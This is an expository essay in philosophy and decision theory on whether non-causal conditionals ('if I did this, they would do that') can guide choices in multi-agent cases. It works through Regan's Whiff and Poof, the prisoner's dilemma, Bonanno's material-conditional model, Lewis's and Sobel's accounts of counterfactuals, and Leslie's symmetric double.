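# Non-causal subjunctive conditionals about other agents' choices in multi-agent decisions

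## Choices by several agents and the conditionals used to assess them

When people choose at the same time and without contact, they can affect each other's results without affecting each other's choices. To compare her options, each person needs some idea of what the others would do if she took each one. Claims of the form "if I did this, they would do that" are subjunctive conditionals about other agents' choices. They are non-causal when the speaker's act has no influence on what the others do. Decision theorists, game theorists and moral philosophers disagree about what could make such a non-causal conditional true, and about whether an agent may rely on it in judging which option is best.

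### Whiff and Poof

Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagined a moral universe with only two agents, Whiff and Poof. Each has a button he can push or leave alone. If both push, the resulting state of the world has a value of 10. If neither does, it has a value of 6. If only one pushes, the value is 0.

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
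| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

These numbers measure how good the whole world turns out to be, not each agent's private payoff, so neither agent can gain at the other's expense. Regan also stipulates that neither can influence the other's choice.

Whiff's best act depends on what Poof does. If Poof pushes his button, pushing leads to 10 for Whiff's choice and not pushing leads to 0. If Poof doesn't push, pushing leads to 0 and not pushing leads to 6. Regan concludes that we cannot say what Whiff should do until we specify how Poof behaves. This isn't due to Whiff's ignorance, since even an onlooker who knew everything about the buttons and their effects would still need to know what Poof does.

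The 10 in the table is the value of Whiff and Poof both pushing. Whiff chooses only the row and Poof chooses the column, so the 10 alone isn't enough to establish that both should push, though perhaps they should.

Someone might instead treat Poof as equally likely to push or not. Pushing is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 to Whiff, and not pushing ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3, so he should push. This already assumes something about Poof, and Regan shows that it leads to a good result only because of the particular values in the example. Suppose the outcome in which Whiff pushes and Poof doesn't is worth 5 instead of 0, and the other values stay the same. If each treats the other as equally likely to push or not, Whiff should push (7.5 against 3) and Poof should not (5.5 against 5). The result is worth 5, which is less than the 6 they would get if neither pushed.

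### Causal independence and the prisoner's dilemma

Two choices are causally independent when neither causally influences the other. Whiff cannot signal to Poof, threaten him or set him an example. Game theorists make the same assumption when they use a table to represent a game with simultaneous moves. Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner’s Dilemma* cites William Harper, who counts causal independence as part of the idealisation behind such tables, and Robert Stalnaker, who holds that one player's choice cannot influence the beliefs or actions of the others. Causally independent choices can still be correlated. Two people who learned to decide from the same teacher might reliably do the same thing in separate rooms, though neither makes the other do it.

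Bonanno's own example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players can cooperate or defect. Here the players have separate payoffs. The first number in each cell of the table is Player 1's payoff, and the second is Player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

One option dominates another when it gives the agent a better result whatever the other agent does. For Player 1, defecting dominates cooperating because she gets 3 instead of 2 if Player 2 cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Player 2 defects. The same holds for Player 2. If both defect, they get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 2 each they would get by both cooperating. Neither Whiff nor Poof has a dominant option, so dominance can't settle their case the way it seems to settle the dilemma.

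The dilemma is a problem for players who each pursue their own payoff. If a player cared instead about the sum of the payoffs (and adding them made sense, which ordinary game-theoretic payoffs do not guarantee), cooperating would dominate for her, because the sums are 4 for joint cooperation, 3 when only one player defects and 2 for joint defection. Whiff and Poof have a problem even though they share a goal.

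In a dominance argument, Player 2's choice is held fixed while Player 1's varies. To check that defecting is better "whatever Player 2 does", one compares the cells within each column, first with Player 2 cooperating and then with Player 2 defecting.

### Rules that assess acts

"Choose what gives you the highest payoff" and "never choose a dominated option" are act-based rules, meaning they can be written in the form "do the act which ...". Whether an agent has complied depends only on which act she did. Regan calls theories of this kind "exclusively act-oriented" and contrasts them with theories that require an agent to try to follow certain rules, or to reach her decision by a certain procedure.

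Act utilitarianism (AU) is the act-based rule that Regan examines most closely. According to AU, an act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent has better consequences in the circumstances. In Regan's usage, an agent satisfies AU when he does what it requires, whatever his reasons. For example, if Poof does not push his button and Whiff leaves his own alone out of boredom, Whiff has satisfied AU.

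Regan reads AU as an objective theory, in which what Whiff ought to do depends on how things are, not on what Whiff believes. Economists usually use a different standard. Bonanno defines a choice as rational if it is optimal given the agent's preferences and beliefs, so a heavy smoker who is convinced that he has inherited an immunity to lung cancer may rationally carry on smoking. Bonanno's example of a woman at two taps shows how the standards differ. She wants hot water, but someone has swapped the labels without her knowledge. If she turned on the tap marked "cold", hot water would come out. She should therefore turn on that tap under an objective rule, but under a rule based on her beliefs she should turn on the other one, and it would be rational for her to do so.

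Both standards need conditionals about acts the agent does not perform. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, points out that the usual wording of AU makes this easy to miss. Suppose you could help an old lady across the street or go to the pub, and you help her. Going to the pub then literally has no consequences, because you didn't go, so helping her trivially has both the best consequences and the worst. AU makes sense only if it compares what would happen if you did each act. The game theorist Robert Aumann, whom Bonanno quotes, says much the same about games, where a player has to consider what other people would do if she did something different from what she actually does.

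Whiff's table gives a value for every cell, but if Whiff in fact pushes, the table doesn't show which cell he would have ended up in by not pushing. He would certainly have been in the other row, but the column depends on what Poof would have done.

### Material, indicative and subjunctive conditionals

"If" has more than one use, and the differences matter here. Suppose Mary and Tom are the only people in the house, there is a cooked dinner on the table, and Mary in fact cooked it. Consider two sentences adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001):

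- If Mary didn't cook the dinner, Tom cooked it.
- If Mary hadn't cooked the dinner, Tom would have cooked it.

A visitor who doesn't know who cooked should accept the first sentence, because somebody made the dinner and there are only two candidates. The second may well be false, since Tom can't cook and would have ordered a pizza. The first sentence is an indicative conditional, which concerns what is actually the case. The second is a subjunctive conditional, also called a counterfactual, which concerns what would have been the case if things had gone differently. Philosophers write "if A were the case, B would be the case" as A □→ B. Despite the name, a counterfactual can have a true "if" part. For example, someone deciding whether to push a button can ask what would happen if she pushed it, and then push it.

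The material conditional, a logician's simplification, is false when its "if" part is true and its "then" part is false, and true in every other case. Since Mary did cook the dinner, "if Mary didn't cook the dinner, Tom cooked it" is true on this reading, and so is "if Mary didn't cook the dinner, the cat cooked it". Some philosophers defend the material conditional as an account of the ordinary indicative "if", but it is useless as a guide to choice. Suppose that neither Whiff nor Poof pushes. Then "if Whiff pushes, Poof pushes" and "if Whiff pushes, Poof does not push" are both materially true, because Whiff does not push. Pushing is worth 10 on the first conditional and 0 on the second.

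Regan argues that the pair "if I push, Poof will push" and "if I do not push, Poof will not push", read materially, cannot show that Whiff ought to push, though it looks like an excellent reason to do so. Both material conditionals can be true even if Poof would refuse to push regardless of what Whiff does, and in that case Whiff ought not to push. An argument from the pair therefore needs conditionals that are, in Regan's phrase, "more-than-material".

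The indicative is harder to dismiss. If Whiff knows that he and Poof usually think alike, he might accept "if I push, Poof pushes too" in the way the visitor accepts the remark about Tom, as a statement of what he would have reason to believe on learning that he had pushed. Decision theorists have long disputed whether a chooser should care about that or only about what would happen. Grammar doesn't resolve this, because people deciding what to do tend to say "if I push, Poof will push", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports disagreement over whether such sentences belong with the indicatives or the subjunctives. If someone says "if you go in, you will get hurt" outside a building that then collapses, the warning is very easily restated as "if you had gone in, you would have got hurt".

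### The nearest situations

On the standard account in philosophy, which comes from Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973), a subjunctive conditional A □→ B is true if B holds in the possible situations where A holds that otherwise differ least from the actual one. For example, someone who asks what would have happened if a glass had slipped from her hand considers situations in which it falls but which are otherwise much like the real one, with the same hard floor. She ignores situations in which bubble wrap suddenly appears around the glass, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019). The glass breaks in the situations she considers, so it would have broken if it had slipped.

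The procedure depends on keeping some facts and giving up others. To conclude that this match would have lit if I had struck it, we have to keep the facts that the room had oxygen and the match was dry, but give up the fact that the match never burned. Nelson Goodman noticed in 1947 how difficult it is to say which facts to keep without relying on further conditionals of the same sort, and there is still no agreed solution. The formal theory leaves the question open by design. As Bonanno explains, it includes a function that picks out the nearest situations but doesn't itself restrict which situations count as near. He illustrates the problem with a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because it is more likely that the bridge is on fire than that all his friends went crazy at the same moment.

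If neither agent in fact pushes, applying the method to Whiff means considering what Poof does in the nearest situations in which Whiff pushes. Whiff's pushing would have brought about 0 if Poof still doesn't push in those situations, and 10 if he does. The result depends on what one holds fixed from the actual case, for instance Poof's act or the way he makes up his mind.

There may also be more than one nearest situation, and the "then" part may hold in some but not others. Stalnaker assumes a single nearest situation, though he allows that it can be indeterminate which one it is. Lewis permits ties and requires the "then" part to hold in all of them. Hájek thinks that such mixed results are normal. If you had gone to the pub and a coin had then been tossed, it is not true that it would have landed heads, nor that it would have landed tails. Since the remote effects of any act depend on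 countless chance events, he doubts that there is any truth about which of two acts would have had the better consequences overall. This is a serious objection to objective AU in real life. It is less serious for the case of Whiff and Poof, because Regan stipulates the value of each combination of acts, including any effects of chance. He also allows a version of AU that uses objective probabilities, if there are any. His stipulations do not settle how Poof would act.

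### Responses without influence

According to Regan, an agent's situation includes the actual behaviour of the people the agent cannot influence. It also includes how the people the agent can influence would respond to the agent's various acts. Whiff cannot influence Poof, so a full description of Whiff's situation includes whether Poof pushes, but not how Poof would respond to Whiff's acts.

But suppose instead that Poof would push if Whiff pushed and would not push if Whiff did not, even though Whiff has no causal influence on him. If that can be true, Whiff's options are worth 10 and 6, and he can see that he should push without finding out what Poof actually does. Bonanno considers a player who reasons like this in the prisoner's dilemma. She believes that Player 2 will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. She therefore compares a payoff of 2 with a payoff of 1 and cooperates,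 although defecting dominates. Her choice is optimal given her beliefs, so anyone who calls it irrational must fault the beliefs. May an agent who cannot influence someone else's choice still evaluate her own options by a claim that the other person would choose differently if she did?

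## How a claim about what another agent would do decides which option is best

To find out what AU requires of an agent, Regan first lists the acts she could do. He takes all other causally relevant facts as given, so that each act leads to one future, which has a value. Whiff's list contains only pushing and not pushing, and the value of each option depends on what Poof would do if Whiff chose it.

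### Four response patterns

A response pattern specifies what the other agent would do for each of one's own options. Since Whiff has two options and Poof has two acts, there are four patterns. Under the two constant patterns, Poof would either push whatever Whiff did or leave his button alone whatever Whiff did. Under the matching pattern he would do the same as Whiff, and under the opposite pattern he would push only if Whiff didn't. Player 2 in the prisoner's dilemma has the same four patterns, with cooperating in place of pushing. The table below shows the result of each option under each pattern, counting only Player 1's payoff in the dilemma.

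| | Other pushes / cooperates regardless | Other doesn't push / defects regardless | Matching | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If Poof's pattern is constant, Whiff should do whatever Poof does. If it is matching, Whiff should push, because pushing leads to 10 and not pushing leads to 6. If it is opposite, exactly one of them pushes no matter what Whiff does, so both options are worth 0 and AU permits either.

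Defecting gives Player 1 a higher payoff under both constant patterns and under the opposite pattern, where it yields 3 rather than 0. Cooperating is better only under the matching pattern, where it yields 2 rather than 1. A player who cooperates for this reason is no less selfish than one who defects, since both are comparing their own payoffs.

The same calculation works for larger groups. Regan imagines a hundred people who can produce a benefit worth 110 if at least sixty of them take part. Extra participants add nothing, and anyone who stays out produces 1 unit separately. Suppose the other 99 would take part whatever Jones did. The total is then 110 if he joins and 111 if he stays out, so under AU he should stay out. Regan uses the case against a proposal by Peter Singer and others to credit each participant with an equal share of the benefit. Under that proposal, Jones should join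 because his share would be 1.1, more than the 1 unit he would produce by staying out, even though his help adds nothing.

In Regan's example, the others act the same way whatever Jones does. If they would all have done whatever Jones did, joining would have led to 110 units. Staying out would have led to only 100, because each of the hundred would have produced 1 unit and nobody would have produced the benefit. Under AU, Jones should then have joined.

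### Uncertainty about the pattern

An agent who doesn't know which pattern holds can weight the results by probabilities. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the probabilities of the four patterns, in the order of the table, so that they add up to 1. Pushing leads to 10 under the first and third patterns and to 0 under the others, so it is worth 10p₁ + 10p₃. Not pushing is worth 6p₂ + 6p₃. Pushing is therefore better when

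10p₁ + 10p₃ > 6p₂ + 6p₃,

and subtracting 6p₃ from both sides leaves

10p₁ + 4p₃ > 6p₂.

The opposite pattern drops out because it makes both options worth 0.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 2p₁ + 2p₃ and defecting is worth 3p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + 3p₄. Cooperating is better when

p₃ > p₁ + p₂ + 3p₄.

Since the probabilities add up to 1, this is the same as p₃ > ½ + p₄. A player who gives the matching pattern a probability of 0.6 and the opposite pattern 0 should cooperate. If she raises the opposite pattern to 0.15 and keeps the matching pattern at 0.6, she should defect.

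Whiff can have a reason to push even if he is much less confident in matching. If he gives the first pattern a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.8, he should not push, because 10p₁ is 2 and 6p₂ is 4.8. But if he moves 0.3 from the second pattern to matching, the total in favor of pushing rises to 3.2 and the total against falls to 3, so he should push.

The probabilities of the response patterns stay the same whichever option the agent is considering. The calculation is an instance of Gibbard and Harper's formula, which weights the value of each outcome by the probability that the act would lead to it. Decision theorists call the general form of a response pattern a dependency hypothesis. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow describes it as a conjunction of subjunctive conditionals, one for each available act, specifying what would result from that act.

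The method assumes there is always a fact about which outcome each act would lead to. Gallow shows how it goes wrong when there is no such fact. Suppose you can pay $100 to bet on a coin flip, and you get $1 back if you win, so you lose either $99 or $100. If there is no fact about whether you would win, "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" both have a probability of zero. The formula then gives the bet a value of zero, the same as keeping your money, even though the bet is sure to lose at least $99.

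The same thing could happen with Poof. If he would decide by tossing a coin, then on Hájek's view of chance events it is true neither that he would push nor that he wouldn't, so none of the four patterns holds. David Lewis's version of the theory avoids this problem by using conditionals about chances, such as "if Whiff pushed, there would be a 50% chance of Poof pushing".

Suppose the other agent would push or cooperate with probability q if the first agent did the same, and with probability r if the first agent didn't. Pushing is then worth 10q to Whiff, and not pushing is worth 6(1 − r). For Player 1, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 3r + (1 − r), or 1 + 2r, so she should cooperate only if q exceeds r by more than ½. Her best option depends on how much more likely Player 2 would be to cooperate if she did, not on how cooperative he is in general.

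### Constant patterns and dominance

When two choices are causally independent, decision theorists usually set p₃ and p₄ to zero, because they hold fixed in the nearest situations whatever the agent's choice doesn't influence. Suppose that Poof in fact doesn't push. Whiff's pushing wouldn't influence him, so in the nearest situations in which Whiff pushes, Poof still doesn't push. He also doesn't push if Whiff doesn't. If Poof in fact pushes, the same reasoning shows that he would push whatever Whiff did. His pattern is constant in both cases, though Whiff may not know which constant pattern it is.

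This reasoning relies on the rule that one should hold fixed whatever one's act does not influence. Brian Skyrms, one of the founders of causal decision theory, stipulated that his conditionals follow this rule. Gallow points out that conditionals in ordinary English may not always follow it.

There is no need to dispute the rule when one player's choice influences the other's. Bonanno describes a prisoner's dilemma in which Player 2 is a computer that receives Player 1's choice as input and copies it. The choices then match for an ordinary causal reason, and Player 1 would do best to cooperate. She may still rationally defect if she doesn't know about the program and expects Player 2 to defect whatever she does.

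With p₃ and p₄ at zero, Whiff should push if 10p₁ > 6p₂, that is, if p₁ > 3/8, so he still needs to estimate how likely Poof is to push. But Player 1's condition for cooperating becomes 0 > p₁ + p₂, which is impossible, so she should defect whatever she thinks Player 2 will do.

The dominance argument also favors defecting and needs no probabilities, but it assumes that the pattern is constant, meaning that Player 2 would make the same choice whatever Player 1 did. Under that assumption, Player 1 would do better by defecting, because defecting gives her a higher payoff in each column of the payoff table. Under the matching pattern, Player 2 would make whichever choice she made, so her alternatives are 2 from joint cooperation and 1 from joint defection. The dominance argument leaves out this comparison.

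One could also look for dominance in the table of response patterns, where the columns don't depend on what the agent does. Defecting doesn't dominate there, because cooperating does better in the matching column. An agent who thinks matching is possible but unlikely should still defect, as long as p₃ is less than ½ + p₄. However, her reason then depends on her probabilities and the size of the payoffs, and a dominance argument was supposed to work without either.

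### Regan's argument about material conditionals

Whiff might try to derive the matching pattern from two simpler claims: "if I push, Poof will push" and "if I do not push, Poof will not push". Regan considers an act utilitarian who infers both from the fact that Poof is also an act utilitarian, and asks what kind of conditionals the claims would have to be.

If the two conditionals are material, both are true exactly when Whiff and Poof do the same thing. Their truth rules out the pattern in which the two would always act differently, but it leaves the other three. For example, Poof might have left his button alone whatever Whiff did, and Whiff happened not to push either.

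Because of that possibility, Regan denies that the material pair could show that Whiff ought to push. His proof starts from the fact that the pair is consistent with "Poof will not push regardless of what I do", which entails "I should not push". If one claim is consistent with a second, it is also consistent with anything the second entails, so the pair is consistent with "I should not push".

The argument holds even if Whiff is careful and knows for certain that the material pair is true. He then knows only that he and Poof are going to act alike. To compare 10 with 6, he also needs to know that they would have acted alike if he had chosen the other option.

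### Bonanno's defence of the material conditional

Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, argues that the material conditional is the only kind a model of deliberation needs. He prefers it because it requires only elementary logic, whereas subjunctive conditionals, on the standard account, require a similarity ranking of possible situations.

In Bonanno's model, each possible world includes the external facts (the "environment"), the agent's act, the outcome and its value to her. The agent considers some of these worlds possible, and she believes a material conditional if it is true in all the worlds she considers possible. For every available act, these must include at least one world in which she does it. Bonanno assumes this because he thinks people can't deliberate about what to do if they already know what they will do.

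Suppose Whiff is sure that Poof won't push but hasn't decided whether to push himself. He considers two worlds possible, one in which he pushes alone and the result is 0, and one in which neither pushes and the result is 6. "If I push, the result will be 0" is true in both. "If I push, the result will be 10" is false in the first, so Whiff doesn't believe it, although it will be materially true if he doesn't push. The model thus avoids the problem that a material conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false.

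This doesn't yet deal with the pair in Regan's argument. If Whiff considered only two worlds possible, one in which both push and one in which neither does, he would believe both material conditionals and conclude that he should push. Bonanno excludes such beliefs by also assuming independence, which means that if the agent considers an environment possible together with one of her acts, she must consider it possible together with each of her other acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bonanno treats the opponent's choice as part of the environment, and he notes that the assumption rules out a belief that the two players' choices will match.

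His definition of dominance also needs this assumption. One act strictly dominates another if it leads to a better outcome in every environment the agent considers possible. If Player 1 considers only joint cooperation and joint defection possible, she has no environment in which to compare her two acts, so each trivially satisfies the definition of dominating the other.

One of Bonanno's examples, adapted from Allan Gibbard and Keith DeRose, shows why the first assumption isn't enough. Pete and Gus each hold one of three cards numbered 1 to 3. Pete has already won $1,000. He can quit and keep it, or play and either double it if his card is higher than Gus's or lose it all if his card is lower. Gus has the 2. Zack can see Gus's card but not Pete's. He is sure Pete wouldn't play a card he knew to be lower, so he believes "if Pete plays, he will win". Jack can see that Pete has the 1, so he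 believes "if Pete plays, he will lose". If Pete quits, both conditionals are materially true.

Bonanno accepts both conditionals and explains the difference by what each observer knows. But only Jack's would be useful to Pete, who would lose his money if he acted on Zack's. Zack considers both of Pete's acts possible, but in the worlds he considers, Pete plays only with the 3 and quits only with the 1. Zack's conditional therefore reflects what Pete's choice would reveal about Pete's card. This is harmless for an observer who isn't choosing. Whiff's belief that he and Poof will act alike may be of the same sort, and if so, it would be no better as a guide to whether he should push.

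Bonanno defends independence by arguing that people deliberating shouldn't treat their own beliefs or choices as evidence. He develops an example by Andy Egan in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but not if it costs him his life. He is certain that he isn't one, so he plans to press. A friend tells him about a study in which every psychopath was certain of not being one, as was a fraction q of everyone else. If p is the proportion of psychopaths among those tested, Paul's certainty now suggests a probability of p / (p + (1 − p)q) that he is a psychopath, which is about 9% if p is 1% and q is 10%. Paul decides not to press. The friend adds that all the psychopaths in the study chose to press, so Paul's new decision is evidence that he isn't one, which gives him a reason to press after all.

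Bonanno concludes from this circle that a theory of deliberation should forbid such inferences. The circle arises because Paul's plan not to press gives him evidence in favour of pressing. Whiff faces no such circle if he and Poof usually think alike, because his plan to push would be evidence that Poof will push, which would be a reason to stick to the plan. Paul's predicament therefore doesn't show that Whiff must ignore the correlation. Bonanno also has an argument that applies more widely. He agrees with the philosopher Henry Kyburg that to regard your own choice as free is to regard it as giving you no evidence about anything else. Anyone who thinks that a free choice can also be a typical one will want a further reason to accept this.

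Regan's argument is compatible with what Bonanno establishes. Bonanno's model contains a function that assigns an outcome to every combination of act and environment, including acts the agent doesn't go on to do. He reports a reviewer's remark that one could read an ordinary decision table as a list of counterfactuals, and one could read this function the same way. The function supplies the information that Regan found missing from the pair of material conditionals. With it, and with beliefs that satisfy independence, a deliberator can compare her options without a separate theory of nearest situations. But the truth of two material conditionals alone still gives her no reason to act, and Bonanno needs a special assumption to exclude certain beliefs, including the pair that Regan rejected.

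The model also covers only the time before the choice. Once Whiff has decided not to push, he no longer considers any world possible in which he pushes, so he trivially believes every material conditional that begins "if I push". Bonanno acknowledges this and proposes that after choosing, an agent can assert "if I had done A, the result would have been X" if she believed the corresponding material conditional beforehand. The counterfactual then restates her earlier belief, which may have been wrong. That is enough to assess whether her choice was rational given her beliefs, but not whether Whiff satisfied objective AU, which depends on what Poof would actually have done.

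Bonanno's framework could accommodate a matching pattern if the environment were the pattern itself instead of Poof's act. Whiff could then be certain that Poof would match him, consider both of his own acts possible, and believe that pushing leads to 10 and not pushing to 6. This would satisfy independence, since his belief about the pattern would be the same whichever act he considered. It would also be a natural way to model the computer that copies Player 1's choice. But if Poof is causally independent of Whiff, Whiff would first need a reason to believe the pattern holds.

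## What could make such a claim true without causal influence

Whiff would find it easiest to believe in a matching pattern if Poof were very much like him. In *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* (Heighn, 2022), an agent plays the dilemma against her psychological twin. They choose in separate rooms without communicating, so their choices are causally independent. But each knows that the other reasons in the same way from the same considerations, so it is natural for her to think "if I cooperated, my twin would cooperate".

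Suppose both in fact defect and the payoffs are those in Bonanno's table, so each gets 1. She would have got 2 by cooperating if her sentence is true, but 0 if her twin would have defected anyway.

If both cooperate, the "if" and "then" parts of her sentence are both true. Standard accounts count every such conditional as true, even if the twin cooperated by coincidence. Vessel (2003), in *Counterfactuals for Consequentialists*, argues that some of these conditionals must be false for certain kinds of consequentialist reasoning to be coherent, and he modifies Lewis's theory to allow for this. On the unmodified theory, her sentence tests for a connection between the two choices only when the agent defects. When the agent cooperates, the conditional that tests for one is "if I defected, my twin would defect".

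### Keeping the past fixed

In 1979 David Lewis proposed a way of ranking possible situations that usually leaves the past as it was. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, sets out its priorities, which are roughly these, in order of importance:

1. Avoid large and widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly as large as possible.
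3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity.

If the world is deterministic, the past and the laws together fixed the agent's defection. For her to have cooperated, the past or the laws would have had to be different. On Lewis's ranking, the nearest situation in which she cooperates matches the actual world until shortly before her choice. Then a few neurons in her brain fire in a way that the actual laws don't allow, which philosophers call a small miracle. She cooperates, and events follow the actual laws from then on. Nothing from her room reaches her twin before he chooses, so he defects as he actually did, and she gets 0.

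Two other situations are less near on Lewis's ranking. In one, a second small miracle occurs in the twin's brain and he cooperates as well. They still choose alike, but this adds a violation of law, and the events in his room no longer match the actual ones. In the other, there is no miracle and the past is different all the way back. This gives up the exact match with the actual past, which matters more than avoiding a small miracle. Her sentence is therefore false on this reading, and her twin's pattern is constant.

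Supposing that she cooperated then means supposing that she and her twin briefly stopped being alike. She may object that this isn't the case she was asking about, since their likeness was her whole reason for the belief. A defender of Lewis can reply that she can predict her twin's choice from their likeness, but that the likeness doesn't make his choice depend on hers.

### Letting the past differ

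To evaluate a backtracking conditional, we first ask how she would have come to cooperate. Suppose that she and her twin learned to decide from the same teacher, who taught them to defect, and that she would have cooperated only if the teacher had taught cooperation instead. With that lesson, both would have cooperated and she would have gotten 2, so her sentence is true. Since both actually defect, her twin's choice matches hers whether she cooperates or defects.

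Whether the claim is true depends on which part of the past we change. If she would have cooperated only because of a remark she overheard that morning, her twin, who didn't hear it, would still have defected. It also matters that the two had a common teacher. Two strangers might have come to reason the same way independently, and then changing how one reasons would not change how the other does, unless we insist that they would still have reasoned alike. Functional decision theorists do hold that sharing a procedure is itself what makes such claims true.

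Stern thinks someone who backtracks in order to choose well is asking the wrong question. His example is Pete Carroll, the coach of the Seattle Seahawks, whose team lost a Super Bowl after he called a pass on its last offensive play. Carroll could ask what would have had to happen earlier in the game for him to call a run instead. But if he wants to call better plays in future, he should hold the circumstances of the choice fixed and ask what effects the choice has. The twin case is harder than Carroll's because the circumstance the agent most wants to know about is what someone just like her is doing.

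### Keeping the laws fixed

Some philosophers don't accept even small miracles. In *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Schwarz describes Cian Dorr's view that if we had acted differently in a normal deterministic world, the laws would have been the same and the past would have been different. If determinism works in both directions of time, so that the complete state of the world at one moment fixes its state at every other, then every earlier moment would have been different. If the agent had cooperated, for example, the world would have been at least slightly different a million years ago.

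It doesn't follow that her twin would have cooperated. The past might have differed only in the positions of a few particles, with no noticeable effect until they made a difference in her brain, and no effect on her twin's choice. If we keep the laws fixed, we need only a past from which they lead to her cooperating, and it can be very close to the actual one. Someone who backtracks instead looks for a plausible story of how she came to cooperate, such as a different lesson.

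Holding the laws fixed isn't enough to guarantee that the twins' choices would match. If the twins are exact duplicates, particle for particle, in duplicate rooms, and would still have been duplicates had she cooperated, then whatever led her to cooperate would also have led him to cooperate. But the laws alone don't guarantee that they would still have been duplicates, so that has to be held fixed as well.

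### Sobel's causal conditional

Jordan Howard Sobel, a decision theorist, built the exclusion of non-causal dependence into his definition. As Schwarz reports it, Sobel's conditional "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if and only if one of the following holds:

- B is actually true, and it would still be true if A were.
- B is actually false, but if A were true, that would cause B to be true.

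The twin in fact defects, so "my twin would cooperate" falls under the second clause, which requires his cooperating to be a causal consequence of hers. The case stipulates that it wouldn't be, so her sentence is false, regardless of their upbringing or how alike they are. The same reasoning excludes a matching pattern for any two causally independent agents.

According to the first clause, the twin would defect if she cooperated, provided that he would still defect if she cooperated. The "would" in that proviso is an ordinary subjunctive, which still needs interpreting. If the past stays fixed, the proviso holds and his pattern is constant. If one backtracks to the teacher, the proviso fails, and on Sobel's conditional it is then true neither that the twin would cooperate nor that he would defect. So the definition can exclude a matching pattern, but it needs something like Lewis's reading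 to establish a constant one.

### Counterfactual dependence and causation

Sobel's extra clause is needed only if some counterfactual dependence is non-causal, and there are good reasons to think that some is. In *Noncausal connections* (1993), Jaegwon Kim starts with an ordinary causal case, a match that would not have ignited if nobody had struck it. He argues that causation is only one of several relations by which one event can depend on another.

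Kim's best-known example is Xanthippe, the wife of Socrates. She became a widow at the very moment Socrates died in prison, although she was at home. If he had not died then, she would not have become a widow then. But no causal process ran from the prison to her home to make her a widow. Kim concludes that her becoming a widow depended on his death but was not caused by it.

Paul Helm replied in 1975 that becoming a widow is not an event (reported in Theopolis Institute, *Cambridge Non-Events*, 2008). It changes Xanthippe's relation to Socrates but nothing in Xanthippe, so in Helm's view it can't depend on other events, causally or otherwise. Even if he is right about what counts as an event, the conditional about her widowhood is still true.

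In a simpler example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, you would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", but writing "rr" is part of writing "Larry", so it doesn't cause it. For this reason Lewis counts dependence as causal only between distinct events, meaning that they are not identical and neither is part of the other or implies it.

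The twins' choices are distinct in this sense, because his cooperating isn't part of hers, and hers doesn't imply his in the way a husband's death implies that his wife is a widow. So although Kim's example shows that dependence without causation is possible, it isn't a model for the twins' case.

The distinctness of their choices is a problem for her. In *Causation*, Lewis tries to use counterfactuals to distinguish real causes from effects and side effects, and on his theory non-backtracking dependence between distinct events is causal. If both "if I cooperated, he would cooperate" and "if I defected, he would defect" were true on a non-backtracking reading, her choice would be a cause of his. Anyone who wants both to be true without causal influence must therefore read them as backtracking conditionals or reject Lewis's theory of causation.

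A common cause can also link two distinct events. Stern uses an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which a court may order an execution. If it does, the captain signals to two executioners, X and Y, each of whom fires if and only if the captain signals. Either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. Let U be 1 if the court gives the order and 0 if it doesn't, and let C, X, Y and D stand in the same way for the signal, the two shots and the prisoner's death. Then:

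C = U, X = C, Y = C, D = max{X, Y}

Suppose there is no order, so every variable is 0, and we ask what would have happened if X had fired. Someone who backtracks keeps all the equations, so X = 1 requires C = 1 and U = 1, and Y would have fired too. Someone who imagines an intervention, meaning an outside manipulation independent of X's usual causes, replaces the equation X = C with X = 1 and leaves the others alone. C and Y then stay at 0, but D becomes max{1, 0} = 1, so the prisoner would have died from X's shot alone.

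X's shot doesn't cause Y's on either calculation. The same equations describe the twins if the teacher's lesson replaces the captain's signal and cooperating replaces firing. Intervening on her choice leaves his unchanged, as Lewis's small miracle does, but an intervention assumes a diagram of what causes what. Lewis couldn't start from such a diagram because he hoped to explain causation through counterfactuals. James Woodward, whom Stern cites, thinks this ambition hampers Lewis, because causal terms are the natural way to explain which situations count as near in non-backtracking counterfactuals.

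### Leslie's double

John Leslie's *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* describes a deterministic universe with two symmetrical halves. A traveller crossing a plain comes to what looks like a gigantic mirror, but when he pushes against it, he feels flesh instead of glass. He is touching his duplicate in the other half, who is identical to him except that left and right are reversed. Because the universe is symmetrical and deterministic, whenever the traveller throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one too.

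Leslie accepts that the traveller throws only one stone and that the double's own hand throws the other. If the traveller sees a snake creeping up on his double, he is afraid because another snake must be creeping up on him, and his own fear makes him run. But Leslie claims that by throwing a stone the traveller can ensure that his double throws one. He means that if the traveller were to throw, the double would throw, not only that the throw would be good evidence about the double.

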